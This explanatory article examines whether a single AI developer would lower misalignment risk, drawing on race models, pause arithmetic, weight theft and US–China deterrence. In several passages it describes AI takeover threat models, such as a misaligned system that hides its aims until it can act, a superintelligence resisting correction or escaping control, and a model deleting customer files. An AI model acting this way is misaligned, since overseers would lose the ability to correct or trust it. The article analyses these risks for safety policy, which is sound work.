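# Accepting centralized AI development to reduce misalignment risk

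## The proposal and the premises it rests on

Centralized AI development is a proposal for a single organization to train the most capable AI models, instead of the several companies that now compete to do so. People who favor it on safety grounds argue that competition makes developers rush, that rushed developers take less care, and that careless developers are more likely to build an AI system that escapes human control. In return for lower risk, they accept that one organization, and the few people who lead it, would hold an unusual amount of power. Supporters also have other reasons, such as guarding models against theft or keeping one country ahead of another, but these reasons and the safety argument do not depend on each other.

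### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people are paid for, at lower cost. This definition is close to the one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. It is stricter than some uses of the term, since the system must cost less than human workers at every level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task.

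Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, each generation can speed up the arrival of the next, producing a burst of progress called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) acknowledges that the explosion's speed, its duration, and how far one organization could carry it without outside help are all unknown.

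An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that nobody intended. Misalignment risk is the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe, especially by taking power. In an AI takeover, they gain lasting control over the world.

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. It matters because a developer nine months ahead can stop for six months to test and repair a model and still be first. A decisive strategic advantage is much larger and would let its holder dominate the world if it chose to. Forethought's examples, which it admits are speculative, include automating nearly the whole economy, disarming every other military without bloodshed, and stopping anyone else from building superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is the usual explanation of how a lead of months could grow into such an advantage.

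Power concentration means that a small group of humans uses AI to gain the power to make the important decisions for everyone. It doesn't require misaligned AI. Successful alignment helps make it possible, because the people who build the first AGI have to choose whose wishes it will follow, and the most obvious choice is their own governing board.

### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Several American companies build the most capable ("frontier") models, and those models are close in capability. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's best model at 58 on its composite index, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese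 company Moonshot, scored 46. Moonshot has since published that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can now copy it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 it matched the best American model publicly available 93 days earlier. The gap is wider in hacking and other cyber skills, where the research group Epoch AI, in its running list of findings *Open-weight models*, puts the best model with public weights six to seven months behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Test scores cover only released models, and some companies may have stronger ones in private.

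On this evidence, no developer has a lead large enough to slow down without being overtaken. A single project would have to come from mergers, government action, or one company suddenly moving far ahead of the others.

### What counts as centralized

Development is centralized when only one project does pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires general abilities from an enormous body of data. A project here is any organization, private or public, that trains the most capable models. The definition depends on pretraining because the project's power would come from sole control of the newest models. Other companies can still adapt and sell models under centralized development. For example, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sketches a single project that does only pretraining and safety testing, and that has to share models close to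 its best with private companies, which adapt them and sell access. If five companies do pretraining and need a central body's approval before each larger training run, development is not centralized, however strict the body is.

Centralization differs from three policies that people often mention alongside it. Licensing requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, but any number of developers may hold a license. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, which would be a power of this kind. Common safety rules tell every developer how to work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with rules on risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the company, along with a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. A pause stops all developers,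 even if there is only one. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China over an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

A single project could operate under strict rules and pause partway through development. Its supporters favor it largely because pausing would be easier than with several developers. But the case for slower or better supervised development does not by itself justify having only one developer.

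The proposals also differ in how far the monopoly would extend. Forethought's 2024 note concerns a single western project, with Chinese developers still in the race, whereas the international project in the 2026 note is meant to have a worldwide monopoly on AGI, at least in the short term. A wider monopoly leaves less racing but also fewer outsiders able to check the people running it.

Proposals take three forms:

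- One company pulls so far ahead of its rivals that they no longer put pressure on it.
- One country merges its developers into a national project.
- A coalition of countries sponsors and oversees a joint project, and its members ban frontier training outside it.

Strictly speaking, a company with a large lead does not meet the definition while others are still pretraining. But it belongs with the other two because a large enough lead would give it the same freedom to slow down.

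### The argument

The case for accepting centralization has five premises.

1. Competition between developers raises misalignment risk.
2. Centralizing development would lower that risk by a worthwhile amount.
3. Centralizing would raise the risk of power concentration by less than it lowers misalignment risk, once one weights each outcome by how bad it is.
4. No cheaper measure would give the same safety.
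5. Someone may legitimately impose the arrangement.

If all five hold, centralizing is the right choice. If any one fails, the conclusion does not follow, and this is a heavier burden than it may seem. A reader who thought each premise 80% likely, and treated them as independent, would give the whole set about one chance in three. (They are not really independent. Good regulation, for instance, would weaken premises 2 and 4 together.)

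Competition gives each developer a reason to build new capabilities before the others do, and safety work takes time. According to Forethought's 2024 note, racing makes it harder to invest in safety generally, and harder to slow down between human-level and superintelligent AI, when safety work is particularly valuable. Amodei, who runs one of the competitors, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also thinks that a good practice spreads once it wins recruits and customers for the company that started it, and that this "Race to the Top" is a powerful counterweight. If the counterweight were stronger than the race to the bottom, premise 1 would be false and the argument would fail, because centralizing would remove a source of safety and hand over power without making AI safer.

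Racing may well be dangerous, though, even if a single project would do little to fix it. Teams inside one organization can still race each other. An American project would still have Chinese rivals, who might speed up in response. The project would also have to use its freedom from competition to work on safety, which a monopolist could do but wouldn't have to, and it would need enough time. Sources disagree widely about how much time is enough. Forethought's 2026 note on an international project suggests that pauses of only a few months each could be very valuable. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, a national project could not gain enough time by itself, though a worldwide one might. If alignment turns out to be easy, even hurried developers will manage it. Premise 2 is therefore most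 plausible if alignment is moderately difficult, so that a few extra months or a year or two settle the outcome, and no one yet knows whether it is.

Premise 3 weighs how much centralizing would reduce the risk of AI takeover against how much it would increase the concentration of power. Power might become quite concentrated even with several developers, so only the additional concentration counts against a single project. Suppose, with invented figures, that centralizing cut the chance of AI takeover by 4 percentage points and raised the chance of lasting rule by a small group by 8. Centralizing would then be worthwhile only for someone who thought such rule less than half as bad as AI takeover. One can dispute the premise on the facts, by arguing that the 8 should be higher or the 4 lower, or on moral grounds, by arguing that the two outcomes are closer in badness than that. Someone could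 make either objection and still accept that centralizing would reduce the risk of AI takeover. In its 2024 note, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would make power far more concentrated and would not reduce the risk of AI takeover by much.

Centralization could be worth its risks and still be the wrong choice if an alternative is better. Someone who thinks that licensing, common rules or a pause would reduce misalignment risk as much, while concentrating less power, can accept premises 1 to 3 and reject the conclusion. It is easy to bias the comparison by setting a well-run single project against an unregulated market, or a well-regulated market against a single project without checks. Forethought suspects that the good and bad versions of each arrangement differ much more than the arrangements themselves do. It adds that the good versions of both depend heavily on the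 US government doing its job well. This weakens a natural defense of premise 4, that governments are too clumsy to regulate several AI companies, because a government that clumsy could not be relied on to oversee one enormously powerful project.

Premise 5 concerns who may centralize AI development, while the first four concern whether centralizing would turn out well. Companies would have to give up their main business, excluded countries would have to accept their exclusion, and everyone would have to live with decisions that a few people made. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power, but legitimacy at home does not obviously extend to decisions for the world. The 2026 proposal for a coalition has nine founding countries, and Forethought admits that such a group is "unrepresentative and unjust to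 most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. Someone who rejects premise 5 can still agree that centralizing would turn out well, but would say that supporters must first win the consent of the people affected. Readers who judge institutions only by their results will not treat this as a separate premise, and will count illegitimacy under premise 3, to the extent that it provokes resistance or abuse.

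The proposal assumes that there is a choice about whether to centralize. Some supporters hold that centralization is coming anyway, so the only useful work is making it go well. They argue that training costs are rising, that self-improving AI may put one developer too far ahead for others to catch up, and that governments will probably step in for reasons of national security. Forethought disputed each of these arguments in a 2024 note. Rising costs favor fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs, though the true threshold is probably higher because two sellers tend to push prices down. Outside oversight and a requirement to share models nearly as capable as the best could keep a leader from getting too far ahead, and governments can get involved through contracts and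 partnerships without owning a single centralized project. Two years after the note appeared, at least three American companies still compete at the frontier. This is some evidence against inevitability, but it comes only from the period before AI research is automated, and the claim about self-improving AI concerns what happens afterwards.

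## Whether fewer developers means less misalignment risk

The safety argument holds only if competition makes developers less careful and the last remaining developer would be more careful than the competitors it replaces. Most formal work is about the effect of competition, and much of it builds on a short 2013 paper.

### A race in which the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can do harm. If s is the winner's safety level, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

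A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the strongest is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without inviting a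 challenge, so it chooses

s = Δ/e,

or total safety if Δ is larger than e.

The lead is measured in units of the advantage a team gains by dropping every precaution, so a lead of 0.25 is a quarter of what the runner-up could gain that way. The chance of disaster is then as follows.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
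| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead.

Extra teams are dangerous here because they shrink the lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, where a high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra information usually raises the risk too. With µ = 4 and enmity at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

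| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows no one's capability, including its own, chooses one safety level for all cases. Adding teams sometimes makes the race safer. This happens when teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With µ, the importance of capability, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

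In this model, the best score always wins, so even a tiny lead secures the whole prize. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of competing states, varies how much a small lead improves the odds of winning and finds that races are usually more dangerous when it improves them more. Information about rivals can also make the race in that model safer, since states that discover they are far apart compete less.

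The bigger problem with applying the model to a single project (n = 1) is that it treats competition as the only reason to take risks. A lone team has no rivals to outrun and loses nothing else by being safe, so in the model it would choose total safety and disaster would be impossible. A real monopolist might hurry for profit or prestige, or might not know how to make its AI safe at any speed.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) allows for a careless monopolist. The firm in its model decides whether to deploy an AI system at once or test it first, and it pays for only part of the harm that an unsafe system would do. Its timing is right for society only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. A firm that kept half the benefit but would pay for only a tenth of the harm would deploy too early even without competitors. A firm would also pay for only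 part of the harm from an AI takeover, because no company could compensate the world for it.

### Newer models and an experiment

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that must divide a budget between speed and safety. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts spending toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they can expect AGI to leave them worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm that had dropped out just as much, so each may as well stay in and try to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on precautions.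 This favors a merger, which leaves fewer firms with more resources each.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race between AI companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the chance of catastrophe during that period is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. It falls to 6% under a common rule that sets every company's research speed at the level best for all of them jointly. Setting the number of companies to one in Gan's formula also gives 6%, because a lone company has no prize to lose and no rivals to endanger.

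The gap comes from how companies value delay. A company in a three-way race accepts one more month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period) by at least 8.3 points. Companies acting jointly would accept the delay if it lowered the hazard by 0.25 points. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from the prize for market leadership, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to rivals, and 0.25 from an ordinary preference for getting paid sooner.

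If only one of the three companies slows to the jointly best speed, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. In November 2026, Amodei announced a six-week delay at Anthropic, a small real case of one company slowing by itself. Raising every company's safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the risk only to about 54%, because it makes racing less dangerous and the companies respond by racing harder.

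These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that three companies race at the assumed speed. If the input is 25% instead, the common rule saves 21 percentage points rather than 69. In the model, each company also keeps its own computing power however many companies there are, whereas a merged project would pool its members' chips and might move faster. The model does support the conclusion that a prize for leadership can cause far more racing than impatience alone, if the danger is anywhere near as large as Gan assumes.

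Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while a safe level of capability rises steadily. If either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that both start at the safe level can advance together as it rises. In between, either outcome is possible, so two identical industries could behave differently. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, information about rivals usually makes restraint harder. Their teams choose a safety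 level only once, so they can't use what they know to reward or punish each other.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that making a catastrophe worse does not slow the race if it would hit every player alike, because its size cancels out of each player's choice between waiting and going first. The two models differ in what waiting achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses can hold down the highest capability in the industry, and with it the danger. If a rival will go ahead regardless, waiting only determines who causes the disaster. A rival seems more likely to do so when there are five developers than when there are two, particularly if they keep their best models secret.

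Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers ran imaginary AI companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, describes its rules. Each round, a safe move costs money and advances a company by 1, while an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 and adds to the risk of a later setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front takes the prize. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move. This suggests that the trailing developer may be the most reckless, which matters if a losing team's AI can also do harm. However, a game for a modest prize can't show how executives would treat a risk to everyone alive.

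### Repeated gambles

If any developer's AI could cause a catastrophe, having fewer developers may be safer even when nobody is racing, because each AGI project adds its own risk. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. With five such projects whose failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

Independence between projects is a strong assumption. Frontier developers use similar training methods, read the same research and hire from one another, so a flaw in a method they all use could make them all fail at once. If each project still has a 5% risk, some of that risk could come from a shared flaw that would cause disaster at every project.

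| Part of each project's 5% that comes from a shared flaw | Total risk with five projects |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 2.5 points | 14% |
| 4 points | 9% |
| All 5 points | 5% |

Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has the same effect. Someone who estimates a 5% risk may mean a 95% chance that standard methods work for every project and a 5% chance that they work for none. In that case, closing four of the five projects would not reduce the risk.

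Similar technology reduces the number of separate gambles, but Choi and colleagues find that two firms are also more likely to rush when their systems are similar. A firm gains most from being early when its rival's product would also have been safe, because there is then a market to take from the rival. Similar systems tend to be safe together, which gives each firm more reason to be early.

Another problem with the gambles argument is that it is based on the number of developers rather than the number of dangerous systems. A single project that trains five generations of increasingly capable AI also takes five gambles. Centralizing helps if the project examines each system before training the next and stops when the results are bad. It helps much less if the project trains the same series without those checks. The single project's risk might also rise above 5%. It would still be safer than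 five independent projects if its risk stayed below 23%, but if most of the risk comes from a shared flaw, its risk would have to stay below 9%.

### What a lead buys

The favored time to use a lead to pause is after AI becomes about as good as people at research but before it becomes far better. By then AI systems can do much of the safety research, so a month achieves more than it would with human researchers alone. People also still have a fair chance of catching a system that misbehaves, whereas a superintelligent one might be able to resist correction. But the AI systems doing the safety research may themselves be misaligned, so people would have to check their work, which takes up part of the time gained.

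Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the months might reduce the risk. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later system, and a year of it at the normal rate removes nearly two-thirds of the remaining danger. If development pauses at the start of the period, when AI has just automated machine-learning engineering, the 75% risk falls to about 66% with a three-month pause, 57% with six months and 40% with twelve. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment about a strict safety regime, and Gan fitted the rate of learning to it. The figures for shorter pauses therefore follow from that judgment and aren't independent evidence for it.

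If the leads are as Amodei describes and the gap with China stayed the same, the top American company might be able to pause for three months, and a merged American project for six to twelve. In Gan's scenario, the longer pause would reduce the risk by roughly 9 to 26 percentage points more than the shorter one. That would be a large benefit, but it depends on a high starting risk and steady progress in safety research.

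The timing of a pause matters because progress speeds up. In the same scenario, the full period lasts 18 months, but the second half of the gain in capability takes only the last three. A rival three months behind is therefore halfway along the scale when the leader reaches the end, and it gets there three months later. A project that uses its lead to pause early won't have those months when its systems are more dangerous.

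Pausing can do harm too. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and if safety research makes no progress in that time, the pause only adds exposure to that danger. In Gan's model, neither racing nor coordinated companies would slow down under those conditions. Supporters of a pause also need to keep existing systems under control while it lasts.

### What competition does for safety

Teams merged into one project might still race each other for chips, promotions and credit. But a team loses less when a colleague wins than when another company does, and a common boss can tell everyone to stop. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a merger leaves the number of teams unchanged but lowers their enmity. With µ = 1 and every capability known, five teams at maximum enmity have an 83% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.1, their chance is 22%, far below the 67% for two teams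 at maximum enmity. A merger could therefore make AI much safer even if the internal race continued. Other ways of making developers mind less about losing would also reduce the risk in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

Competition also gives developers some reasons to be careful. Forethought lists three: developers may scrutinize competitors' systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead to considerable spending on preventing many types of accident. For example, a company whose model invents facts or deletes a customer's files will lose business to competitors with more reliable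 models.

Competition on safety is a good reason to expect fewer ordinary faults, but a much weaker reason to expect protection against takeover by a system that hides its aims. A misaligned system waiting for an opportunity would behave well in everyday use, so its customers would have nothing to complain about. They could rely on experts or a government agency to test for hidden misalignment, much as patients rely on drug regulators, but then the market would reward safety only as well as the tests measured it. Customers may also tolerate visible misbehavior from a more capable model.

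Rivalry can even delay a release. Choi and colleagues find that when testing before deployment is imprecise, a firm may wait and let a competitor find out whether the technology is safe. However, they assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm, which would be impossible after an AI takeover.

The more serious loss from centralizing would be independent error-checking. If a single project settles on a flawed approach to alignment, no other developer will be trying a different one that might reveal the flaw. The project could hire internal critics, run several approaches in parallel and invite outside evaluators, but its leaders would still decide how much the critics saw and whether to act on their findings. A rival developer doesn't need permission to build a system another way and publish the comparison. However, rivals can usually examine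 only released models, while the most dangerous ones may still be inside the company, and developers that all use the same method will tend to miss the same flaw.

The models of racing leave out this kind of scrutiny, and the omission matters most for the choice between two developers and one. In Gan's figures, going from four companies to three lowers the risk by 6 points, from three to two by 22, and from two to one by 47. But the last step also removes the only outside developer able to check the work. Someone who trusts the figures should want a single project, while someone who thinks scrutiny prevents many disasters might prefer two developers and accept some racing.

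### Whether one careful project can make up for a careless one

Adding up the risks from each developer makes sense only if one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, whatever other systems exist. People who think so usually argue that attack is easier than defense, because humans are fragile and a misaligned AI could threaten key people or release an engineered disease. An aligned system that had already been running for three months might not be able to prevent that.

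The opposite view is that one careful project can make the others safer, and that having more projects raises the chance of this happening. A careful project might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or run experiments showing that ordinary training leads to systems that seek power. It might also show that careful development is profitable, which would leave its rivals with no excuse for being less careful.

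Suppose that each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment. With one project, there is a 60% chance that nobody solves it. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, but the chance that at least one fails is 99%. People disagree about which of these two figures matters more because they disagree about whether a project that succeeds could rescue the world from one that fails, or whether a single failure would be fatal.

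A careful developer faces practical obstacles to making other developers safer. Sharing an alignment method could mean giving competitors valuable secrets, and evidence of danger helps only if other developers act on it. Some may not act unless a government makes them, so the careful developer's success would depend on regulation. Its evidence might still persuade the government to regulate, but if the only project were careless, there would be no careful developer to produce that evidence.

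Whether fewer developers means less misalignment risk probably depends on how capable AI is. While AI systems are too weak to overpower anyone, a careless developer can do only limited damage, and careful developers have time to share what they learn. Once a single system can design weapons able to kill most people, humanity might not recover from one failure, so the case for fewer developers becomes much stronger. Keeping several developers for now and centralizing shortly before that point would combine the advantages of both arrangements, but someone would have to recognize in time that the point was approaching.

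## How rival countries would respond to a single project

If China responded to a merger of American AI projects by speeding up, the race between the two governments could be more dangerous than the race between companies that it replaced. Centralizing would then raise misalignment risk as well as concentrate power. This objection would not apply to a worldwide monopoly that included every capable country, but most of the literature deals with an American project and a Chinese rival.

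### What would happen to the lead

A merged project could train its models on all the chips that its members now use separately. Forethought points out that this could reduce racing even though it speeds up American development, because the project could use the months it gained to pause for longer later.

A single American project might not gain a longer lead over China that it could use to reduce misalignment risk. China might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The project could lose time to bureaucracy, and it would have fewer competing ideas to draw on. Even if the United States kept its lead, a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it hard to justify stopping while it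 was ahead.

These effects can change the answer. Suppose the top American company is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of China. With separate companies and no common rules, it can pause for three months. The table uses invented figures to work out how long a merged project would pause.

| Months | Mild Chinese response | Strong Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
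| Lead over China before the merger | 9 | 9 |
| Gain from pooling chips | +3 | +3 |
| Loss from reorganizing | −1 | −1 |
| Loss because China speeds up | −1 | −4 |
| Loss from extra theft and sabotage | −1 | −3 |
| Lead when it is time to pause | 9 | 4 |
| Pause the government allows | 6 (two-thirds of the lead) | 2 (half of the lead) |

Under the mild response, merging doubles the pause from three months to six. Under the strong response, merging cuts the pause to two months. The merged project would still have a four-month lead, so it could pause for longer than the separate companies, but only if the government let it use more than three-quarters of that lead to pause. With a nine-month lead, using more than a third would be enough.

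A hurried Chinese project would also be dangerous in itself. Suppose that merging cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by American AI from 20% to 15%, while haste raised the chance of one caused by Chinese AI from 10% to 18%. If the two risks are independent, the total rises from 28% to about 30%, although the American project has become safer. (The sum is too pessimistic if a safe American superintelligence could prevent a Chinese disaster.)

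Whether a merger improves safety depends on how hostile the rival countries are to each other as well as on how long the lead is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a merger that made the lead 50% longer would not improve safety if it also raised the enmity between the two countries by 50%.

### Stealing the model

A single theft of a model's weights can wipe out a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. It puts AI companies at about level two or three and says quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to level four or five.

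Merging the companies into one project would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and the project could draw on a larger budget and the government's own experts. But its model would be a more valuable target, so thieves would try harder and start sooner, possibly before the defenses were ready. A bigger project would also have more buildings to guard and more employees whom a spy could bribe. And the government could provide or require strong security at the companies without merging them.

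Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of stealing the best model at each of five companies. If its attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, and because the companies are close in capability, any model it stole would be nearly as good as the best of the five. A merged project would be an improvement even if the chance of a theft from it were 50%. But a method that gets past one company's defenses may well get past the others'. If the attempts all succeed or fail together, the chance of a theft from the five companies is only 20%, and a merged project with a 50% chance of theft would be worse.

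Forethought expects centralizing to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and the strongest reason to try. Stopping weaker thieves would still be useful, since a terrorist group with a stolen model is also dangerous, but it wouldn't do much to protect the lead over China.

Pausing makes security harder, because a project that trains a dangerous model and studies it for six months has to guard it throughout. A rival country that steals the model during that time may start using it immediately, before anyone knows whether it is safe.

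### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two beliefs that supporters of a national race usually hold: that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is far too dangerous.

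If superintelligence could disarm China, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop an American project. If spying let them keep up, the United States would gain no lead. If it didn't, they would have reason to attack before the project finished. They might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centers and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not risk nuclear war by retaliating.

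Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not try to stop an American superintelligence project, and find a problem with each. China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but data centers, electricity use and supply chains are hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but it would expect that only in a close race, which would leave the American project no time for safety.

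The belief in a decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so such an advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. That would leave researchers little time to test whether their control methods still work, and a system able to defeat every army would be very hard to stop if it escaped.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back unless the other races. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

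Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, but by revising the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume.

| What happens | Payoff according to a supporter of racing | Payoff after the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. For instance, if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They lower the payoff from racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A country with AI at level 30 might overpower a country at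 level 15 but not one at level 29. They raise the payoff when both hold back because the countries could then cooperate on safety.

After these changes, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. That is three times the threshold in Katzke and Futerman's illustration, so the amount of trust needed depends heavily on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely on their numbers only for the ranking of the outcomes.

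Both papers argue against racing, and a single project meant to make a pause possible would not be racing in their sense. But China would find it hard to tell such a project from one meant to win, because both would put a country's chips and best researchers under one command. The American government could promise to pause, but it could also break the promise once it was ahead.

The spying dilemma is less convincing if spying can partly succeed. A rival that expected to steal each new model four months late would still be behind, but it might not be desperate enough to start a war. The American project would then have a short but usable lead.

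Even a cautious government could decide to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. They would change their minds only if shown that American restraint could bring the chance of China building it below 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint makes a rival substantially less likely to race, but they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

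How China would respond to a merger of American AI projects depends largely on whether it is already racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that it is. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, a merger might start the race that its supporters believe is already under way. But public behavior is weak evidence about secret programs, and a country that is short of chips might want to race and be unable to.

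### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a rival would sabotage a national project rather than simply try to outrun it. The paper describes a government compound in the desert, filled with chips and top researchers, which satellites could easily spot and missiles could hit. China would have reason to stop the project because it would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or lost control of its AI.

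"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which countries would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear war. A country could begin with spying and then move to secret sabotage, such as bribing an employee to tamper with training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control a data center's power or cooling. Missile strikes would come after that, followed by wider hostilities. Burying the data centers would make them harder to hit, but construction would take three to five times as long, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

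Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of sabotage would make each superpower hesitate to try for a monopoly. They want governments to keep the standoff stable by stating in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, building data centers far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. If they are right, a national project would never get to use its lead. AI development might still slow down, but because of the threat of sabotage rather than the merger.

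Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the standoff would last. Chips and training methods keep improving, so developers may eventually be able to build dangerous systems without huge data centers that a rival can find and attack. Better security could also rule out the milder forms of sabotage and leave missiles as the only threat. The arrangement also works only if both sides understand it. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system might fire on a data center and start a nuclear war.

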